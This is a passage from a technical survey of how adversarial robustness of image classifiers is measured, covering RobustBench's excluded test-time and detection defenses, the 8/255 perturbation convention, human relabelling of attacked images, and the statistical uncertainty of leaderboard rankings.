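Comparing each defense with its static model separates what the test-time step adds from what adversarial training had already achieved. Of the five defenses built on a robust network, four made the network weaker and one left it unchanged. Some of the losses are only a point or two on about 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that these defenses didn't help than that they did harm. Lee and Kim later also found Kang's defense weaker than its underlying network, at 49.28% compared with 53.69%. Kang's defense is also the flagged neural differential equation entry on RobustBench, so the leaderboard's rule against test-time optimisation has not excluded every defense of this kind.

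Alfarra's defense shows why a test-time step can look effective without adding robustness. It adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare rounding errors, this cannot change the label, so the defense and the static model have the same adversarial examples. But confidence is now high almost everywhere, so attacks that follow small changes in confidence, such as Square Attack, get little information. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, both had 66.6% robust accuracy.

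Part of the overestimate for Kang's and Mao's defenses came from the images AutoAttack returns. The defenses' developers ran AutoAttack on the static model and passed the resulting images to the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the model already misclassifies it, so with a robust network most of the images passed on were unmodified. This procedure gave Kang's defense a robust accuracy of 60.9%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead passed on the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the static model, and got 52.2%.

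Yoon's defense, which purifies images with a generative model, is the exception in the lower half of the table. It gives an undefended classifier 33.7% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim separately measured 33.48%, so the gain seems real, though it is about half of what the developers reported.

The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next. Each combined known parts, such as APGD, BPDA, EOT or images transferred from the static model, but the evaluators had to work out which combination suited each defense. For this reason, Croce and colleagues argue for keeping such defenses off the leaderboard.

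### Defenses that reject suspicious inputs

A detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. RobustBench cannot include one, because it requires a score for each class and has no option to reject. Ordinary robust accuracy would also be the wrong measure, since it counts a rejected adversarial image as a failure even though the detector is meant to reject it. Counting only rejected attacks would be just as misleading, because a program that rejects every input would get a perfect score.

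*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a definition that avoids both problems. A detector is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each perturbed version within the budget. Suppose a detector labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly. For 25 of them, an attacker finds a perturbed version that the detector accepts and mislabels. For another 40, the attacker can only cause a rejection, and the remaining 25 always keep the right label. Ordinary robust accuracy is 25%, and robust accuracy with detection is 65%.

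This leaves the question of whether 65% is plausible, because detectors had no well-tested baseline like adversarial training to compare against. Tramèr supplied one by proving that a detector robust at some budget yields a classifier robust at half that budget. Take a detector that is robust on an image x at 8/255. The new classifier receives a version of x that an attacker has changed by at most 4/255, and it works as follows:

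1. It runs the detector, and if the detector gives a label, it returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, it searches all images within 4/255 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within 4/255 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4/255 of the input, and so within 8/255 of x. The detector is robust within that distance, so any image it accepts there gets the right label. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

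This classifier can't be run in practice, because finding an accepted image near the input is intractable when the detector is a neural network. If robust classification were hard only because of the computation it needs at test time, a detector could therefore be much better than today's classifiers without contradicting the theorem. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that the limit is data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. He doesn't claim to have proved this.

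He used the result to check the published claims of 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the implied classifier would have been far more robust than any known one. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Another claimed at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another. Most developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that were not adapted to them. A filter that recognises AutoAttack's traces would pass the same kind of test.

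Passing Tramèr's check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues claimed at least 66% for their detector at 8/255, which looked plausible because the best classifier reached 79% at 4/255. But the detector was one of five randomized defenses that Gao and colleagues broke without EOT, and their attack on it had a success rate of 96.1%.

The factor of two holds up well when robustness is proven rather than measured with attacks. A certified classifier had 39% provable robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr cautions that his theorem means less for certificates, because unlimited computation could certify any robust network by trying every perturbation.

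### Reliable scores or unmeasured progress

Without the exclusions, DiffPure's original 71.29% would have put it almost 5 points ahead of the 2021 leader on RobustBench. Later attacks lowered its accuracy by at least 20 points. The ranking by best known accuracy would eventually have corrected this, but DiffPure would have led until someone built a better attack. The problem also affects comparisons between types of defense. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that purifiers did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT.

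However, the exclusions hide some results that look like progress. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim scored each defense by its worst attack and still found DiffPure slightly ahead of the best adversarially trained networks, at 82.97% against 82.32% for the larger design. Their own improved purifier reached 83.75%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 42.15%, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network they tested. These leads are small, and Lee and Kim measured them before Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients. With exact gradients and other classifiers, Kassis and colleagues found majority scores of only 30% to 33% on ImageNet. They concentrated on L-infinity, so the L2 result still needs a retest. Croce and colleagues also acknowledge that randomness can give provable robustness, which a ranking by attack results does not measure.

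On the evidence so far, the exclusions have kept out many more false gains than real ones. But they protect only the leaderboard, since developers of excluded defenses can still run AutoAttack themselves and compare their scores with those of adversarially trained networks, as DiffPure's developers did.

Croce and colleagues' promise to lift the rules depends on a standard evaluation, which researchers have only partly agreed on. Other researchers adopted Lee and Kim's guideline of PGD with 20 draws per step, but *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) used only 5. Talluri's survey of nine sources in *AUTO-ART* (2026) still lists a standard protocol for randomized defenses as an open need and suggests at least 50 draws. A ranking of purifiers would have to fix the number of draws, how runs are combined and how gradients are computed. In the tests of DiffPure,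 the score differed by 22 points between a majority vote and a requirement of ten correct runs, and by 28 points between gradient methods.

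## The 8/255 perturbation budget as a convention

Almost every CIFAR-10 score so far applies to a single perturbation budget, 8/255 under L-infinity, which lets each colour value change by up to about 3% of its range. The definition of robust accuracy doesn't require this number, and a developer could just as well test at 6/255 or 10/255.

### Where the number came from

Research on small perturbations began without a standard size for them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the practice of counting a model's errors within a fixed distance of each image to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who meant it as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

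In 2017 Madry and colleagues trained and attacked their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Their method became the standard defense, so anyone claiming to improve on it needed a score at the same budget. RobustBench adopted 8/255 in 2020. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 8/255 to both train and test the network that led the ranking in April 2026. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images, then repeats the comparison at 8/255 because CIFAR-10 benchmarks commonly use it, and finds the same trends.

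RobustBench's 4/255 budget for ImageNet also comes from earlier papers. A smaller budget makes sense for larger images, because an attacker who can change every colour value by a fixed amount gains power as the number of values grows. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 1.7. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the length can reach 6.1 even at 4/255.

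In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues found that the same perturbation budget fooled networks more often at higher image resolutions. They trained ordinary networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces and ran AutoAttack with a budget of only 0.5/255. It succeeded on 11% of images at 32 by 32 pixels, 28% at 64 by 64 and 62% at 128 by 128.

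### Entries at 0.031

Some developers rounded 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. The late-2020 version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* marks six of its 46 CIFAR-10 L-infinity entries as using 0.031. The difference is about a tenth of one 8-bit colour level, or 1.2% of the budget.

Using 0.031 instead of 8/255 shrinks the budget by about a tenth of a 1/255 step. One marked network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. If accuracy falls linearly between the two, it drops about 4 points per step, so the smaller budget raises robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. The table applies this estimate to a crowded part of the ranking, assuming that the marked scores come from attacks at 0.031.

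| Rank in late 2020 | Budget | Listed accuracy | Estimate at 8/255 | Rank by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.031 | 53.57% | 53.2% | 17 |
| 16 | 8/255 | 53.51% | 53.5% | 15 |
| 17 | 8/255 | 53.42% | 53.4% | 16 |
| 18 | 0.031 | 53.34% | 53.0% | 18 |
| 19 | 0.031 | 53.08% | 52.7% | 20 |
| 20 | 0.031 | 52.86% | 52.4% | 21 |
| 21 | 8/255 | 52.81% | 52.8% | 19 |

Six of the seven would move, none by more than two places. The other two marked entries have no close neighbours and would stay where they are.

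### Why a shared number helps

If one network has 60% robust accuracy at 6/255 and another has 55% at 8/255, a reader can't tell which is better. A common budget makes the results comparable and stops developers from reporting whichever budget makes their defense look best. Gilmer and colleagues criticize the convention but acknowledge that the number of papers using norm-based measures shows how much clear rules encourage follow-up research.

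The budget also lets evaluators reuse the original labels. Only the original test images have labels, and the attacks create millions of new images. If no change of up to 8/255 can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else, every image within the budget keeps the label "cat", and software can score the whole test without human review.

### Which attackers the budget describes

The budget is harder to defend as a description of real attackers. Nearly all the defense papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, well over fifty, assume an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm bound. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

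| What the attacker must submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| An image people can't tell from the original | None found |
| Any version that keeps the content | Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't arouse suspicion | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Anything that carries a given payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone |

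Many papers motivate their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

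They tested Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was still unbroken at its budget of 0.3, against two attacks that ignore the budget. Changing only the background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network. Neither result contradicts the network's score at 0.3, but both attacks leave the digit readable.

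The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that lower clean accuracy make this easier. The April 2026 leader mislabels 6.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 5.2% for the undefended network in the last row.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often attackers appear. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers who respect the budget. The share of correct answers is then

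$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

Based on RobustBench's figures, the 2026 leader beats the undefended network once q exceeds 1.5%. The threshold is 15% for Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defense, with a threshold of 7.1%. The calculation doesn't cover attackers who ignore the budget, whom Gilmer and colleagues consider the realistic ones. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the original toy problem and this critique, adds that work on small perturbations can still be useful basic research.

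### Is AutoAttack at 8/255 too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues object that 8/255 is unrealistically large. They trained networks without any defense, attacked them, and trained a simple detector to tell attacked images from clean ones. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break each colour channel into coarse and fine patterns, then feeds the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector. The table gives their results for the detector that takes only the image as input.

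| AutoAttack budget | CIFAR-10: fools network | Also undetected | ImageNet at 128 × 128: fools network | Also undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% | 98.5% | 41.0% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 9.6% | 100% | 44.3% |

Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, escaped the detector on 53% and 43% of CIFAR-10 images while fooling the network every time. Both search for the smallest change that works, while most of AutoAttack uses the full budget. Random guessing would miss about half the attacks, so the detector was nearly useless against these two. It seems to respond mainly to the size of the change. On ImageNet, AutoAttack at 1/255 escaped it about as often as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner did.

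Lorenz and colleagues also argue that CIFAR-10 results don't carry over to larger images. At 8/255, the share of successful and undetected attacks on ImageNet fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. At 1/255, the shares were 49%, 55% and 47%, with no such trend. A second detector, which also reads the network's internal values, caught far more of the small perturbations, letting through only 6.7% of attacks at 1/255 on the largest ImageNet images.

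Nobody attacked the detector in these experiments. Lorenz and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of attack that it then had to catch, so it had the advantage of responding to known attacks. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes that escape it, as with the hypothetical filter for AutoAttack's traces. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many published detectors.

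The networks also had no defense, so AutoAttack could fool them with a budget far smaller than 8/255. At 4/255 it already fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image. Against the 2026 leader, the same attacks at 8/255 fail on 73.71% of images. The budget may therefore be excessive for undefended networks but still a hard test for the ones that RobustBench ranks.

### When the attack changes the right answer

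Showing people the attacked images can test the assumption that an image keeps its label after a change of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of their research group labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, a vision-language model, was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

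An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the raters. In the rest, the raters could not make out any clear object.

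On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that human performance on this benchmark levels off near 90%, so a classifier that sees images as people do could not get a perfect score.

The attack explains only part of the shortfall. The raters did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images, which puts them at roughly 85% to 89%. Several hundred of their errors would therefore have happened without an attack, and the perturbations account for something like 6 of the missing 9.5 points.

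The sample is also small, and the raters were not independent of the project. The 90% figure does not measure human robustness, because AutoAttack chose its changes to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people could lower their accuracy further.

A second estimate of the ceiling comes from training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic data sets of different size and quality, and fitted formulas for how the loss on the test images, which combines clean and attacked performance, falls as models and training sets grow. The loss approaches a floor, which they convert to accuracy with a fitted line:

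$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\times\text{loss}$$

With perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas has a floor of 0.48, which gives 90%, and another has a floor of 0.52, which gives 87%. With one of their best image generators, the floors are 0.56 and 0.55, or about 84%. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but the 90% is an extrapolation far beyond any network they trained. They estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10^21 for their best network.

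With a ceiling near 90%, the leaderboard's top network has about 17 points left to gain rather than 26. A network scoring well above 90% would have to keep the original label on images that people would relabel. Attacks on more robust networks tend to produce images that fool people more often, so this mismatch with human labels should grow as scores rise.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. But their network misclassified all 727 of these images, so removing them favours it over its rivals. AutoAttack would create a different set of invalid images for each network, and people would have to check every set to make the benchmark fair.

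### Curves and crossings

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a curve that starts at clean accuracy when the budget is zero and falls to 0% when the budget is unlimited. The curves of two networks can cross, so their ranking can depend on the budget. In the late-2020 ranking, the network by Carmon and colleagues had 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, while the network two places above it had 87.67% and 60.65%. If accuracy falls roughly linearly between 0 and 8/255 for both, Carmon's network is more accurate at budgets below about 5/255.

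Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the whole curve instead. For each image they find the smallest change that fools the network, and they use the area under the curve as the score. With d as that smallest change, counted as zero for images the network already gets wrong, and ρ(ε) as robust accuracy at budget ε,

$$\int_0^{\infty}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

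The area is therefore the average distance to the nearest adversarial example the attacks found. Suppose network A fails on five images at distances of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 6 steps, and network B at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7.

| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 60% |
| 5/255 | 20% | 40% |
| 6/255 | 0% | 20% |
| Average distance | 4.4 steps | 4.6 steps |

A leaderboard at 4/255 would put A well ahead. A leaderboard at 5/255 would put B ahead, and so would the average distance.

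Something similar happens with two ImageNet networks, one by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues. At 4/255, the strongest set of attacks left them with 54.1% and 45.3% robust accuracy, but their average distances differ by only about 1%, and Chen's network overtakes the other beyond 4/255. Rodriguez-Munoz's network ranks first of the ten ImageNet networks at 4/255 but fourth by average distance.

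The next table compares the two ways of ranking the 30 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested. The counts come from their published scores for their largest combination of attacks.

| Ranking | Standard budget | Networks that change rank | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 7 of 20 | 2 places |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 6 of 10 | 3 places |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 16 of 20 | 11 places |
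| ImageNet, L2 | 3.0 | 4 of 10 | 1 place |

Under L1, only neighbouring networks swap ranks. The large changes are in the CIFAR-10 ranking under L2, where a network that Jiang and colleagues trained for L1 rises from 14th to third, and one that Maini and colleagues trained for three norms at once rises from 15th to seventh. Most of the networks they pass were trained only for L-infinity. Those networks do well at an L2 budget of 0.5 but lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

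Scionis and colleagues count more movement because they follow AutoAttack's ranking across ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks move by at least five places at some point, and under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks move by at least two. Part of that movement comes from very small budgets, where the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy.

The number of attack steps can also change how networks rank. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "budget" to mean the number of steps and keeps the perturbation size fixed. The study tested 42 pretrained image networks without adversarial training. One kept 60.1% of its correct answers under 10 steps of PGD but only 8.4% under 200, while another lost only 2 points. A network's result under 10 steps was almost unrelated to how much it lost between 10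 and 200. The L-infinity test had to use a perturbation of 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10, to leave differences worth measuring.

### Are the networks fitted to 8/255?

Developers train their networks for the 8/255 budget. The clearest sign of overfitting to it would be a network whose accuracy is high at 8/255 but collapses just beyond, as happened with Madry and colleagues' MNIST network beyond 0.3. The smallest perturbation needed to fool such a network would be, on average, small for its score.

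On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, none of the 20 networks stands out in this way, and ranking them by average distance moves none by more than two places. *OODRobustBench* tested several hundred networks and similarly found that scores at 8/255 predicted scores at 12/255 almost perfectly.

A few comparisons depend on the choice of 8/255. A network by Gowal and colleagues is 1.2 points behind one by Cui and colleagues at 8/255, but its average distance is almost 5% larger. Its advantage probably lies beyond 8/255, because networks at this level start with similar clean accuracy. However, the only crossing that Scionis and colleagues report beyond the standard L-infinity budget is between the ImageNet pair. Lower in the ranking, networks by Engstrom and colleagues and by Addepalli and colleagues are practically tied at 8/255, with 51.5% and 51.2%, but the Addepalli network's average distance is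 11% larger.

Rodriguez-Munoz's ImageNet network looks most like a defense fitted to one budget, with a top score at 4/255 but a much weaker result over the whole curve. It is also the network whose L2 robustness AutoAttack overstated by at least 4.8 points. Its curve alone can't show whether its developers tuned it to 4/255 or their method happens to work best against small perturbations.

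## How small a difference in robust accuracy the test sets can show

The Engstrom and Addepalli networks scored 51.5% and 51.2% on 1,000 test images, a difference of three images. RobustBench computes its CIFAR-10 scores on 10,000 images, but adjacent places on the leaderboard are still often only a few images apart. A different random sample of images would have changed some of the rankings.

### The interval around one score

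Robust accuracy under a fixed attack behaves like the share of heads in a series of coin flips. For a measured robust accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If researchers drew many test sets from the same source and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the network's accuracy under that attack on all images from that source. The table gives the interval's width at a robust accuracy of 70%.

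| Images | 95% interval at 70% | Where evaluators use this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 | RobustBench, ImageNet |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 | CIFAR-10.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | Scionis and colleagues; re-tests of test-time defenses |
| 512 | ±4.0 | DiffPure's original test, where 71.29% is 365 images |
| 256 | ±5.6 | Kassis and colleagues |
| 128 | ±7.9 | *Ensemble everything everywhere* |

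Halving the interval takes four times as many images. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, but Croce and colleagues found attacking them all too slow, so they drew 5,000 at random and score every network on those.

Recht and colleagues used the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which at 10,000 images extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score. It differs from the formula above mainly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a defense fails on all 128 test images, the formula gives 0% with no uncertainty, while the exact interval runs from 0% to 2.8%.

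### Two networks on the same images

Checking whether two networks' confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, because it treats the scores as if each network had been tested on its own random images. Both were tested on the same images, so a blurry photograph that both networks misclassify lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference between them.

McNemar's test uses only the images on which the networks disagree. Suppose network A scores 70.0% and network B 69.4% on 10,000 images:

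| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 6,670 | 330 |
| A fails | 270 | 2,730 |

If the networks were equally good, each of the 600 disagreements would be a coin flip. Six hundred flips give 300 heads on average with a standard deviation of 12.2, and A has 330. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{330-270}{\sqrt{600}}\approx2.4$$

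In a paired comparison, A's 0.6-point lead has a standard error of 0.24 points and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.1 points. If the two networks were equally robust, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.4% of the time. An unpaired comparison raises the standard error to 0.65 points, so the same lead is only 0.9 standard errors and would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

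The smallest lead the test can detect therefore depends on how often the networks disagree. The next table gives the lead, in percentage points, needed to reach 1.96 standard errors.

| Images on which the networks disagree | 10,000 images | 5,000 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 6% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.52 |
| 15% | 0.76 | 1.07 | 2.40 |
| 42% | 1.27 | 1.80 | 4.02 |

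Two networks with 70% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree, with one right and the other wrong, on 42% of images. The ordinary ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues studied disagreed on 15% on average. Adversarially trained networks with similar designs may well disagree less, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether they do because it lists only each network's overall accuracy. To find out, an evaluator has to download both networks, attack them and record the result for each image.

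### Seeds and software

AutoAttack starts from random points and Square Attack makes random changes, so a second run can give a slightly different score. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks. The standard deviation was at most 0.018 points, or about two images in 10,000, and on one network all four runs gave the same score. They also found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network changed by up to 0.16 points between versions of PyTorch. They suspected that the versions resize images slightly differently, so they kept the software versions fixed.

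Details such as how images are prepared can change a model's rank. In May 2022 Croce and colleagues corrected how their software prepared images for the ImageNet corruption ranking, which involves no adversarial attacks, and the top two entries swapped places.

Training adds much more variation than the attack does. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small CIFAR-10 network on PGD images with three random seeds. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 46.95%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of training gave 23.78%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true value behind the 0.54 could plausibly be between 0.3 and 3.4 points.

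| Source of variation | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack's random seed | standard deviation up to 0.018 |
| Software version (ImageNet, clean accuracy) | shift of up to 0.16 |
| Budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 | shift of about 0.4 |
| Training seed | standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.54 |
| Draw of 10,000 test images, at 70% | standard deviation of 0.46 |

RobustBench ranks particular trained networks, so the training seed is irrelevant to whether one of them is more robust than another. Papers usually claim that a method is better, and that claim has to hold when someone trains the network again. The same work reports that its regularizer consistently improves robustness under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, adding it to a single-step training method raised average robust accuracy from 22.68% to 22.93%. With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.10, the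 gain is about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance. At 32/255, the method collapsed to 0% without the regularizer and kept 3.46% with it, so the benefit there is clear.

Results from TRADES training can vary far more than this. Two CIFAR-100 runs that differed only in the random seed scored 20% and 10% under AutoAttack.

### The top entry's luck

The highest of many scores tends to be too high even if nobody has tuned anything, because the winning network did well partly by chance, on test images that happened to suit it. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with programs that guess the results of 20 coin flips. A program has a 0.0002 probability of getting 18 or more right. Among 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and a contest organiser might mistake that result for an ability to predict coin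 flips.

If 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and make mistakes independently, the expected best score among them is 90.96% on 10,000 test images and 91.73% on 3,000. On 3,000 images, a new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would count as significantly better than any one of them, but it would score above 91.73% only one time in ten.

Real classifiers share mistakes, which reduces the upward bias in the best score. Using the agreement that Mania and colleagues had measured, Møllersen and Holsbø found that the expected best score on 3,000 images fell from 91.73% to 91.40%. But the spread of the best score roughly doubled, because an easy test set raises all the classifiers' scores together. As a result, the upper end of the best score's interval hardly moved.

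They also propose a correction, which pulls all the scores toward a common value until the average winning score in simulated contests between the adjusted classifiers matches the real winning score. In a Kaggle contest on predicting obesity, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test examples, the correction lowered the best accuracy from 91.16% to 90.50%. They call the method heuristic, and in their simulation of independent, equally accurate classifiers it removed only about a quarter of the bias.

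Luck probably inflates the top RobustBench score only slightly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking under L-infinity, none published after 2024. If all 98 had a true robust accuracy of 70% and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 71.1% on average. But their scores range from 0% to nearly 74%, and a network many points behind has no chance of winning by luck. The leader is 2.1 points ahead of third place, and second place is a modified copy of the leader. A research group could inflate the top score more by choosing the best of several variants and publishing only that one, and the listed scores can't be used to correct for this.

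### Intervals for ranks

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to build a confidence interval for a model's rank from paired tests against every other model on the list. If 3 of 20 models are significantly better, the model's true rank is 4th or worse, and if 12 are significantly worse, its true rank is 8th or better, so the interval runs from 4th to 8th.

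Running many tests at once produces some false alarms, so the method applies Holm's correction. With 19 comparisons and a 5% error rate, the strongest result must have a p-value (the chance of a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good) below 5%/19, the next strongest below 5%/18, and so on until one fails. The bootstrap, a seemingly simpler alternative, resamples the test data and uses the spread of the resulting ranks, but it can be unreliable when models tie. In the simulations for Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models tied, while intervals from paired tests contained them 98% of the time.

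These intervals usually hold for each model separately. Someone who picks the winner from the whole list needs wider intervals that hold for all models at once.

The width of an interval also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on a test with questions from 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they counted each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The narrow intervals apply only to that exact test, so a ranking meant to hold for new subjects needs the wide ones. Likewise, an interval based on CIFAR-10 images covers only new images drawn in the same way, not other kinds of picture.

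*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out that rank intervals assume a single look at the results, but people often check a leaderboard while the evaluation is still running. Evaluators may stop when the order seems clear and test more items only when two models are close, which breaks the intervals' guarantee. The same would happen if a developer ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images and continued only if the new network was close to the record. The paper constructs intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

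### Which places can be told apart

The next table applies these tests to the top ten CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity in RobustBench's April 2026 ranking. Because the leaderboard doesn't show how often the networks disagree, the table uses two assumed disagreement rates, 6% and 15% of images. The rank intervals use the 15% rate and Holm's correction over the other 98 rows, and each interval holds for one network at a time.

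| Place | Best known accuracy | Lead over next place | Separable at 6% | Separable at 15% | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71% | 0.61 | yes | no | 1–2 |
| 2 | 73.10% | 1.51 | yes | yes | 1–2 |
| 3 | 71.59% | 0.52 | yes | no | 3–5 |
| 4 | 71.07% | 0.38 | no | no | 3–5 |
| 5 | 70.69% | 0.98 | yes | yes | 3–6 |
| 6 | 69.71% | 0.77 | yes | yes | 5–7 |
| 7 | 68.94% | 0.88 | yes | yes | 6–8 |
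| 8 | 68.06% | 0.33 | no | no | 7–10 |
| 9 | 67.73% | 0.42 | no | no | 7–10 |
| 10 | 67.31% | 0.75 | yes | no | 8–11 |

Four of the ten leads hold up under either assumption: second over third, fifth over sixth, sixth over seventh and seventh over eighth. The fourth, eighth and ninth places cannot be separated from the places below them even at 6%. The first- and second-place models share most of their weights, so they probably disagree on few images, and the 0.61-point lead may well be real. Fifth place beats sixth in a direct test, but its rank interval includes sixth because the correction for many comparisons requires stronger evidence.

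Further down, the order means much less. Places 62 to 70 run from 53.74% to 52.48%, and no neighbouring pair in that stretch is more than 0.36 points apart, so none can be separated under either assumption. Places 68 and 69 differ by two images. To detect a lead of d between networks that disagree on a share q of images, a test set needs about

$$n\approx\frac{3.84\,q}{d^2}$$

For that pair, with 6% disagreement, this comes to nearly 6 million images.

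The top three defenses in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking have robust accuracies of 42.66%, 42.25% and 41.80%. If any two of them differ in their results on 6% of the test images, the test set is large enough to separate the first from the third, but not the second from either. The third is 2.6 points ahead of the fourth, a clear lead at any level of disagreement. Places 16 and 17 are tied at 31.91%.

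### What more images cannot correct

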